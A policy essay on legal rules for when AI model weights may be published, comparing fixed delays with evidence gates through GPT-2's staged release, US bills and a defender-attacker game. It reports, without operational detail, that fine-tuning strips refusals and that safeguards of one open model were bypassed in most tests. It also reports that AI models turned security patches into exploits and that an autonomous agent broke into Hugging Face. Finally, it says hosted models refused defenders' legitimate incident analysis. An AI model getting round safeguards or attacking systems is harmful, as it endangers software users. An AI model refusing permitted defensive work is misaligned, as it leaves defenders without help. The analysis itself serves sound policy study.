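# Fixed delays or proof of safety: two legal rules for when AI model weights may be released

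## Why the timing of a weight release matters

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with the full set and the necessary hardware can run the model. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Others, such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

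A law that delays the publication of model weights needs a way to end the delay. A fixed delay lets the developer publish once a period set in law has passed, whatever anyone has learned about the model in the meantime. An evidence gate lets the developer publish only after a regulator finds that the model meets a stated standard. The choice between them matters much more because a developer cannot take weights back after publishing them.

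### What the provider can still control

Most people use AI models through hosted access, where the model runs on the provider's servers and users reach it through a chat page or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can monitor use, limit its rate, check who the users are and block any of them at any time, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes. The provider can also change the model without notice, which many users consider a drawback.

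Some providers also offer hosted fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. The customer sends the examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. So the provider can inspect the examples, refuse the job, or switch off the customer's customized model later.

With open weights the provider has none of these controls. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, a malicious user can adapt a private copy and generate harmful material with nobody watching. Cost is still a barrier, but more so for large models than for small ones. In early 2025 they estimated that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, cost $200,000 or more. Even that figure assumes a compressed version, which halves the memory needed by storing each weight at lower precision. Small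 models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model could already run on a personal computer.

Publication is also permanent, because the developer cannot delete copies that others have downloaded. *Recommendations*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warns that it may be impossible to take a capability fully out of circulation once one open-weight model has it, so restrictions work best before that point. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the fact that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, so any later control has to work at some other chokepoint.

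If weights are held back a month too long, people lose a month of use, but a premature release cannot be undone. That alone would be an argument for never releasing weights, so the decision also has to account for the benefits of open weights.

The permanence of a weight release is more worrying because users can remove the model's safety training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, but those refusals are patterns in the weights, and more training can overwrite them. On a hosted service, the provider controls any further training and can add filters outside the model that check inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads the weights controls both the training and the filters. Cheaper fine-tuning methods, some of which train only a small set of added parameters, make refusals even easier to remove. A regulator therefore needs to test the model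 that a determined user could make from the released weights, rather than the version with its refusals intact.

### Benefits, misuse and marginal risk

Much of the case for open weights is their value to research. Scientists need the weights to study how a model works inside or why it fails, and open access lets far more people do this work than the staff of a few companies. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, another chapter of the 2024 report, quotes commenters who gave examples, including researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Open weights also give small businesses models they could not afford to train. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, and the version it relies on will not change unexpectedly. NTIA also warned that restrictions could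 drive talent and investment to more permissive countries.

Some misuse risks are better documented than others. People already use open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented. Those models have well under ten billion parameters, the threshold NTIA used for its main category of concern, so a rule aimed only at the largest models would miss them. The more serious fears concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and rival states that build on published models. The evidence on biological weapons was thin in 2024, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that no study had yet measured how much a model trained on relevant data, such as the virology literature, would help someone develop a weapon.

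NTIA assessed marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if ten published models explain it equally well. NTIA advised the government to step in only where marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights changes over time. The same weights can carry a large marginal risk in January and a small one in December. This may be because defenders spent the year fixing the weaknesses the model could attack, or because somebody else published an equivalent model in June, in which case the danger arrived anyway and further waiting stopped mattering. A low figure in December does not show which of these happened. NTIA calls the time between a leading closed model reaching a capability and an open model matching it the "policymaking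 runway", and urged the government to measure it. Once an open model has matched the capability, a hold on one developer's weights can do little.

### GPT-2, the first well-known staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

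In May the company named its approach "staged release", which generally means widening access to a model in steps, possibly ending with full release of its weights. For GPT-2, the steps were models of increasing size.

| 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI said would follow |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A public discussion of the strategy in six months |
| May | 355 million | A fuller analysis at the six-month mark |
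| August | 774 million | The full model "in a few months", unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |
| November | 1.5 billion | Nothing further: this was the last stage |

The last stage came on November 5, as Synced (2019) reported, almost nine months after the announcement.

In May, OpenAI said it was staging the release to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate the impact of each stage before the next. It said it had considered how easily various users could generate coherent text with each model size, signs of real-world use, demand for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to replicate the model. It did not set a threshold for any of these factors. By August, four research institutions were studying the unreleased full model. One of them, Cornell University, had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's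 news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote that this finding made it more cautious about release.

Three months later, OpenAI released the full model on mixed evidence. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. But a team at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremist groups could do the same. In August, OpenAI had written that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Its own detector in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it called too low to rely on alone. However, OpenAI had never made detection a condition of release, and it published the model partly to help others build better detectors.

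Cornell's credibility scores also influenced the decision. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the full model 6.91, the August model 6.72 and the May model 6.07. OpenAI said the small gain over the August model made it more inclined to release the full model. This marginal-risk reasoning has a weakness that any staged scheme will share, because a developer that releases in small enough increments can find a small marginal risk at each one. Here, the baseline was a model OpenAI had published about eleven weeks earlier, and the gain over the May model was more than four times as large.

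By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet published a full-size model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recounts that Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replication and a plan to release it in open defiance of OpenAI. Models larger than GPT-2 came out between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its plan, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

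The final step therefore looks more like a scheduled release that OpenAI could call off than a standard that the model met. Someone could have cited the fine-tuning results and the weak detector as reasons to hold the weights, or the lack of observed misuse and the rival models as reasons to release them. Nobody outside OpenAI could say which finding would have stopped the release, because the company had not committed to one beforehand.

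Later cases were less orderly. In 2022, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Any rule that requires waiting depends on the developer keeping the weights secure throughout the wait. The term "staged release" is also used more loosely now. According to the blog post *Staged release*, people mostly apply it to models that never leave the provider's servers, and mean little more by it than starting with a narrow group of users or with some features turned off.

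### Who decides, as of December 2026

OpenAI chose its own stages, partners and end date, and developers have mostly done the same since. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* found no standard time frame for staged releases, and noted that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral "staged release board" pick who gets early access, an early proposal to take part of the decision away from developers. Auditors chosen by the developer may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering.

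NTIA considered going further in 2024. Its options for restricting weights included a mandated staged release, in which access widens as the developer evaluates the risks, and a requirement that a government agency review and approve a model's license before the developer releases the weights. For staged release, it cited a comment from Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to withhold weights until a hosted release had run for "a sufficient time period" without substantial harm and there was "a sufficient level of confidence" in the management of risk. His proposal combines a waiting period with an evidence test, and the difficulty in both is deciding what counts as sufficient.

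The agency recommended neither option for the time being. It found too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds and act if a model crossed them. It added that a ban on releases would cut off much of that evidence. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

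As of December 2026, no US federal statute imposes a fixed delay or requires proof of safety before model weights are released. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House's review of new models before release is nominally voluntary, and Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies were exempt. If that is right, the review covers models that providers can still withdraw after release but exempts American open-weight models, which they cannot. The text of the review framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed the range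 of models it covers among the open questions.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but not on when weights may be released. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. From January 1, 2027, large developers in Illinois must also protect their weights against theft, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That duty applies to weights the developer wants to keep private, and the developer remains free to publish them whenever it likes.

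Congress is considering three serious AI bills, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require approval before any advanced model is released. This would be a proof-of-safety rule. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, though most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention no date on which a hold under any of the three bills would end automatically.

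All of this concerns American law; the European Union and China have their own AI rules. Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). A hold that binds only American developers would not restrict those models. An American licensing rule would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

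OpenAI could begin its wait in February 2019 without knowing what would end it. A legislature has to specify in advance what ends the wait, because its law binds developers who may disagree with it and regulators who may prefer not to decide.

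## The two rules and their mixed forms

Three features define a release rule. The first is the default outcome, which is what happens if the regulator does nothing. The second is the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence, which the law can place on the developer or the regulator. The third is whether the developer can know in advance when the wait will end.

A fixed delay lets the developer release the weights after a set period without proving anything, so the release date is known from the first day. An evidence gate requires the developer to convince the regulator that the weights are safe to release, which takes an unpredictable amount of time. If Congress cut the regulator's budget to zero, release would still happen on schedule under a fixed delay but would not happen at all under an evidence gate.

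### Four rules from two dates

Let D be the date in the statute, and let E be the date, if any, on which the regulator accepts that the model meets the standard. A legislature can use either date alone or combine them. If it adds a minimum wait to the gate, the developer may publish at the later of D and E, so even a developer with excellent evidence must wait until D. If it adds a backstop date instead, the developer may publish at the earlier of D and E, so the hold ends at D even if the regulator still has doubts.

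| Rule | Developer may publish at | If the regulator does nothing | Burden of proof | End date known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | D | Release at D | Nobody | Yes |
| Evidence gate | E | Hold | Developer | No |
| Gate with a minimum wait | max(D, E), the later date | Hold | Developer | Only the earliest possible date |
| Gate with a backstop date | min(D, E), the earlier date | Release at D | Developer, for release before D | Only the latest possible date |

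Suppose D is 12 months and three developers each want to publish a model. One satisfies the regulator after 4 months, another after 20 months, and the third never does.

| Rule | E = 4 months | E = 20 months | E = never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Evidence gate | 4 | 20 | never |
| Gate with a minimum wait | 12 | 20 | never |
| Gate with a backstop date | 4 | 12 | 12 |

The evidence gate is stricter than the fixed delay only for models that take longer than D to clear. The 4-month model waits eight months longer under the fixed delay.

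The backstop gate differs from a plain fixed delay only for the 4-month model. It works like a fixed delay that ends early if the developer proves the model is safe, and it never holds a model past month 12, however dangerous the model is. Adding a minimum wait to the plain gate also changes the result only for the 4-month model. Even with different numbers, a backstop gate never releases a model later than either pure rule would, and a gate with a minimum wait never releases one earlier.

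E probably depends on the rule as well as on the model, although the example treats it as a fact about the model alone. A developer who knows that the hold will end at month 12 anyway has less reason to pay for tests that might end it at month 11. Under a minimum wait, neither side gains much by finishing before D.

Anthony Barrett's proposal, which NTIA cited in 2024, is a gate with a minimum wait, but the wait counts only if no substantial harm emerges during it.

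### Proving danger instead of safety

A fifth rule, which can be called an objection rule, lets the developer publish the weights at D unless the regulator has proved by then that the model is dangerous. If the regulator does nothing, the rule has the same effect as a fixed delay. To stop the release, the regulator must produce the evidence itself.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever bears the burden then loses. For the model whose E is never, tests may have shown that it gives real help with building a weapon, or nobody may have managed to design a test that settles the question. An evidence gate holds the weights in both cases, and a backstop date releases them in both. An objection rule holds the weights if tests have shown the danger, but releases them at month 12 if the question is unsettled. It also releases the 20-month model at month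 12, unless the regulator can prove its remaining concerns by then. How well the rule works depends on how good the regulator's tests are. A regulator with poor tests will fail to prove danger even where it exists, and proof that arrives in month 14 comes too late because the weights are already public.

US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill that never became law, comes close to an objection rule. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deployment explicitly included open-source release. Before deploying a model, the developer would run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send the office the results with a written notice. The office could then review the deployment, but its head could prohibit it only after determining that the model posed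 "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill therefore splits the burden. The developer has to produce test results, but the official can impose a prohibition only after reaching a finding of danger. After a prohibition, the burden returns to the developer, who can request another review but must submit new material. Presumably the prohibition stands until the office lifts it. So a model that fails its first review faces a rule much like an evidence gate.

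Under the bill, the office would judge each model's danger against what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model, even one already published. A rival's release could therefore eliminate a model's marginal risk without improving that model's result in the review.

The bill also had a gap that would have mattered far more for open weights than for hosted access. It forbade deploying a model that the office had prohibited, but it did not expressly forbid deploying one while the office was still reviewing it. A company could therefore have released a model on the same day it sent its notice. If the office then prohibited the model, the company could have switched off hosted access but could not have recalled published weights. The bill let the Commerce Secretary set timelines by regulation, which might have closed the gap.

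In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) set out a range of options for blocking unsafe models that would leave the regulator even less room for its own judgment. An agency could seek fines or a ban on further deployments if a developer had not published the required evaluations, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and another would require it to win in court. The proposal has no waiting period and requires no approval before release, so it resembles an objection rule with D set at zero. In extreme cases the agency could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, but this would not work for weights that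 people have already downloaded.

### Permission to publish and a duty to publish

All five rules set the earliest date on which a developer may publish its weights, but none requires publication, so a company that never intends to release its weights can ignore them. A duty to publish would instead set a latest date, and it would be meant to help people who want the weights rather than to protect those who might suffer from their misuse. A legislature that wanted both kinds of law would have to decide what happens if the deadline arrives before the regulator has cleared the model.

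Some software licenses contain a private version of such a commitment. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, a company publishes its source code with limits on commercial use. Each version switches to an ordinary open-source license on a date stated in the terms or four years after its publication, whichever comes first. The company does not have to do anything then, because users already have the code and a license that includes the later permission.

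A promise to publish weights is weaker, because the developer still has to act on it later. The record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how much such promises can leave open. In March 2024 it released Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters. Willison (2024) noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that both the weights and the code came under Apache 2, a standard license that allows almost any use.

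In early August 2025, Musk said that xAI would open Grok 2, and it did so later that month. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes Musk's announcement that the model, "our best model last year," was now open source. The license was more restrictive than Grok-1's. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, it bars anyone from using the model to develop or train other large models and requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists the final weights as available but no training code.

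In the same post, Musk said that xAI would make Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months". Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported this as "within the next six months", a firmer commitment than Musk had made. In February 2026, near the end of the six months, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether Grok 3 would become openly available, as TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported. He set no new date. In July, xAI released the code of a command-line tool, not model weights, according to Willison (2026) in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Whether xAI has published Grok 3's weights is unclear.

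TechBriefly describes a pattern in which xAI open-sources a model once its successor is stable. If that is the trigger, the release depends on xAI's product schedule rather than on a fixed delay. A statutory duty to publish would need to name the date, the files and the license terms, and somebody would need the power to enforce it.

### Clocks that stop, start late or run out

In the formulas, D is a date. Statutes usually give a period instead, such as 90 days or 12 months, and the wording of that period can turn one rule into another.

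Some laws stop the clock while the regulator waits for data. Suppose a law sets a 12-month delay, the regulator asks for test records at the end of month 10, and the developer takes three months to supply them. If the clock keeps running, the developer may publish at month 12, before it has supplied the records. If the clock stops, the release date moves to month 15. This is still a kind of fixed delay if the law caps the total length of the stops. Without a cap, a regulator that can ask for more data and decide for itself when an answer is complete can postpone the release date indefinitely, so the developer in practice faces an evidence gate.

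Under the 2024 US Congress bill, the office could demand whatever additional material it considered necessary and had 90 days to complete a review, but the bill has no provision on whether a demand pauses the 90 days. If a demand does not pause them, a developer could gain by answering slowly, though fines of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance would discourage that.

The start of the period can be just as uncertain. Under the same bill, the 90 days for a first review run from the office's "acceptance" of the developer's notice, while the 90 days for a repeat review run from "receipt" of the request. A developer can prove when the office received something, but acceptance is up to the office, and the bill sets no deadline for it. An understaffed office could therefore leave a notice unaccepted for weeks before the 90 days begin.

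A fixed delay for weights would raise the same question. The 12 months could run from the end of training, the first hosted release or the notice to the regulator, and these could be many months apart. The law would also need to specify whether an updated version of a model starts a new 12-month delay. If it does, a developer that updates its model every few months could publish only versions that are a year old.

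The 2024 bill required the office to finish its review within 90 days but did not specify what would follow if it failed, so the result depends on the bill's default. Because the bill bars only models that the office has prohibited, a developer whose review runs late is free to publish. But the office does not clearly lose its power to prohibit the model, because a prohibition is conditional on the official notifying the developer within five days of completing the review, not on completing the review within 90 days. On a plain reading, the office could finish on day 200 and prohibit a model whose weights had been public since day 91. Under a permit system, a developer whose review ran late could not publish, because it would not yet have a permit.

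OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law requiring the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before public release. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the statute, the developer could deploy without penalty. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, so the wait would end when the evaluation was complete, whatever the result. The rule therefore only resembles an evidence gate with a backstop date. If C is the completion date, the developer could publish at the earlier of C and D, regardless of E.

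Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical commentary that shares the proposal's title, argues that this gate binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. That is right about whether an evaluation happens, but a better-staffed CAISI would also finish sooner, so the developer could publish after a shorter wait. The benefit of the extra staff would be information, which developers would have to disclose along with their response to it.

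A waiting period can also have no legal force. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release, and lobbying had reportedly cut that period from 90 days. A company that declines may lawfully release its model without waiting, so the order itself creates neither a fixed delay nor an evidence gate.

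### Where one licensing bill falls

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft of a bill that it hoped Congress would adopt. The blogger thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would sort AI systems into tiers of concern, starting from the computing power used in training. Models in the high-concern tier would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would score each application against a list of considerations and decide within 60 days. Developers could appeal a refusal, first to a board and then to the courts.

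This is an evidence gate on all three features. The developer has to make the case. The 60 days are a target for the agency's decision, which may be a refusal or a request for revisions, so they do not set a date when the developer may publish. If the agency does not respond, the hold continues, because using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a crime. thezvi notes that the drafters openly considered that the agency might lack the capacity to decide in 60 days, and thinks they should have been more concerned about it.

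For open weights, E might never arrive. The considerations for a deployment permit include evidence that the model will stay aligned with its developer's intentions, and plans to trace its use, keep it out of countries without adequate AI laws, prevent risky modifications and shut it down if necessary. A developer cannot carry out any of these plans after publishing the weights. thezvi finds that open weights would fail five of the eight considerations and concludes that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal. thezvi supports most of the bill's core ideas and thinks this ban would be correct.

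The bill itself is more mixed. A section on open-source models would have officials weigh the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model against the benefits of open collaboration, and would rule out automatic decisions. The scores feed into an overall judgment, so a panel could in principle grant the permit anyway. But a developer couldn't tell from the bill what evidence would be enough, because the agency would write the scoring rules later.

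The Center for AI Policy's next proposal (2025) had the same basic form. Independent auditors would first certify a developer's safeguards against catastrophe. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The proposal exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, so they could publish a model without a permit, whatever its capabilities.

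## What a fixed delay achieves, and how long it should last

A fixed delay doesn't require anyone to determine whether the model is safe, so any safety it brings has to come from what people do during the wait. The best argument for a delay is that it gives defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers lack. For example, a model that can find software flaws helps both companies that want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. If a company gets the model a few months earlier, it can fix many of its flaws before criminals can use the model to find them.

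A fixed delay gives defenders a head start only if they can use the model during the wait. Suppose a law withholds a model's weights for 12 months and the developer keeps the model to itself. Software companies and criminals then get it on the same day, and nobody has used it to fix anything. Postponing the attacks by a year is worth something, but the defenders are no further ahead. A fixed delay by itself only sets the release date for the weights, so a legislature that wants a head start would also have to ensure that defenders have hosted access, or some other early access, from the beginning.

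### Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

Computer security already uses fixed delays. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details only after a set time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the industry norm as 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) makes the economic argument for such a deadline. In their model, a coordinator decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a fix. If the coordinator discloses the flaw immediately, attackers learn about it while every user is still exposed. If the coordinator keeps it secret indefinitely, the vendor can keep putting off an expensive fix, leaving users exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. The best deadline is somewhere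 in between, long enough for the vendor to write the fix and short enough to make it hurry.

One argument for a fixed release date for weights is that it encourages companies to prepare sooner. A software company that knows a powerful model will become downloadable on March 1 has a reason to finish its repairs in February. It has less reason to hurry if it expects a regulator to hold the weights until everyone is ready.

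But the comparison is imperfect. Once a vendor fixes a flaw, that flaw is dealt with, whereas people can use a published model to look for new flaws indefinitely, including in programs not yet written. Even defenders who get ahead of such a model have to keep finding and fixing flaws.

Landolt and colleagues also list three conditions that disclosure deadlines depend on. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before others rediscover it, and attackers must need longer to turn a published patch into an attack than users need to install it. AI weakens all three. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives an example of the third. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla,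 which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that a user could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page. A head start therefore has to last until users have installed the fix, because attackers can learn from a fix that is in the vendor's published code but not yet on users' computers.

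### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues apply the idea of a disclosure deadline to whole AI models. The players in their game are a lab with a new model, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and commits to a window of W one-week rounds. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker has only the previous one until the window ends and the new model becomes public. If W is zero, both get the new model immediately. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both of them for all 48 rounds of the game.

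The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws. Each takes one action a week, and its chance of success depends on the player's AI model. The attacker needs to find a flaw and build a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The defender needs to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take another nine weeks to install the patch, a figure Landolt and colleagues base on industry data about how long companies take to fix flaws. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, but it does less damage as more users install the patch. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to find the flaw it fixes.

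If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. The times below are for a single flaw and add up these average waits, calculated from the rates in the paper.

| AI models in use | Attacker's weeks to a working exploit | Defender's weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o (2024) | 39 | 35 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 7 | 10 |
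| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

Moving both players from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview saves the attacker about five weeks and the defender about three, so the attacker's lead grows. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone puts the defender ahead. An embargo leaves both on Opus 4.6, so neither has the better model. The attacker's lead with the later models depends partly on AI models having improved faster at attack than at defense. When both players have GPT-4o, the defender is slightly ahead by Landolt and colleagues' own rates, although they treat the attacker's lead as structural because the defender has more steps to complete.

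Landolt and colleagues assume that the lab loses 0.05 for each week of waiting, on a scale where one week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw does damage of 1. They look for the window that gives the defender the best result after subtracting this loss. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best window is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The defender's result improves by 3.48, and subtracting the 1.2 lost to delay leaves a net gain of about 2.3. An embargo would cause a loss of 2.4 and open no gap.

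That is a real improvement, but about four-fifths of the attacks still happen. The exact length of the window also deserves little weight. The best window is 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two, and Landolt and colleagues test at most three. They had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value within the range where an intermediate window is best. They describe the result as a strategy rather than a precise duration.

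The success rates are another weak point because they are a language model's estimates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results in five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The estimated weekly chance of building an exploit was 14% with Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates in line with the disagreement between the roles, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 95% of the trials for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for every earlier step. However, the uncertainty is likely to be larger than that disagreement suggests, because five roles played by one model probably share its mistakes.

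The game covers any public release, not just the release of weights. The window ends when the attacker gets the new model, whether through a chat page or a download, so 168 days is not an estimate of how long a law should keep weights private.

### What happened with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

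On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The interval was therefore at most ten weeks, compared with 24 in the game. Anthropic kept the weights of both models private. Whether the defenders' head start ended in June depends on how well the safeguards kept attackers from getting what Glasswing's partners had received.

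The benefit of a delay had shrunk by August at the latest, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiments support the main point, that attackers can build serious exploits with a model anyone can download. A 168-day window that opened in April would have closed between mid-September and mid-October, after GLM-5.3 was already available. The game cannot represent this because it includes only one lab.

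Defenders had not finished by then either. In late October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had started calling "Black October". Lambert took the strain on security responders as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs, but expected the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Finding ten thousand vulnerabilities is only the first step for defenders, and the later steps need people who may already be busy.

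### Who has to wait

The game assumes that the lab can keep the capability from attackers for as long as it likes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. Withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute, meaning another way to get the same capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, train a copy on the hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. A small hospital's IT department usually cannot do any of these things.

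In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year of restriction, about 61% of the attackers would have one, but only 50% of the defenders. The restriction would then be holding back a larger share of the defenders it was meant to protect than of the attackers. That alone does not justify release, because opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, and an open release would give them nearly the whole capability at once. Commey presents the baseline rates as illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

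Hosted access does not always meet defenders' needs. Commey describes a case from July 2026 in which an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but a law that relies on hosted access to give defenders a head start would need to deal with such refusals, perhaps by requiring a less restricted service for vetted users.

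Commey also derives the chance that a head start works. Chosen defenders receive the model at time zero, and everyone else gets it τ years later. The defenders succeed if their protection is in place before the release date and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders finish at a constant average rate of μ per year, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year.

The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the results over all times from zero to τ:

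∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

This matches Proposition 5 in Commey's paper. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would win with unlimited time, and the rest of the formula is the share of those wins that come before the release date.

The table gives the results for several rates. The second row uses Commey's λ of 0.95 with an illustrative μ of 2, so defenders need six months on average. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5.

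| Rates per year | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | No release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (attackers with no substitute), μ = 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.95, μ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| λ = 0.95, μ = 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| λ = 2, μ = 2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
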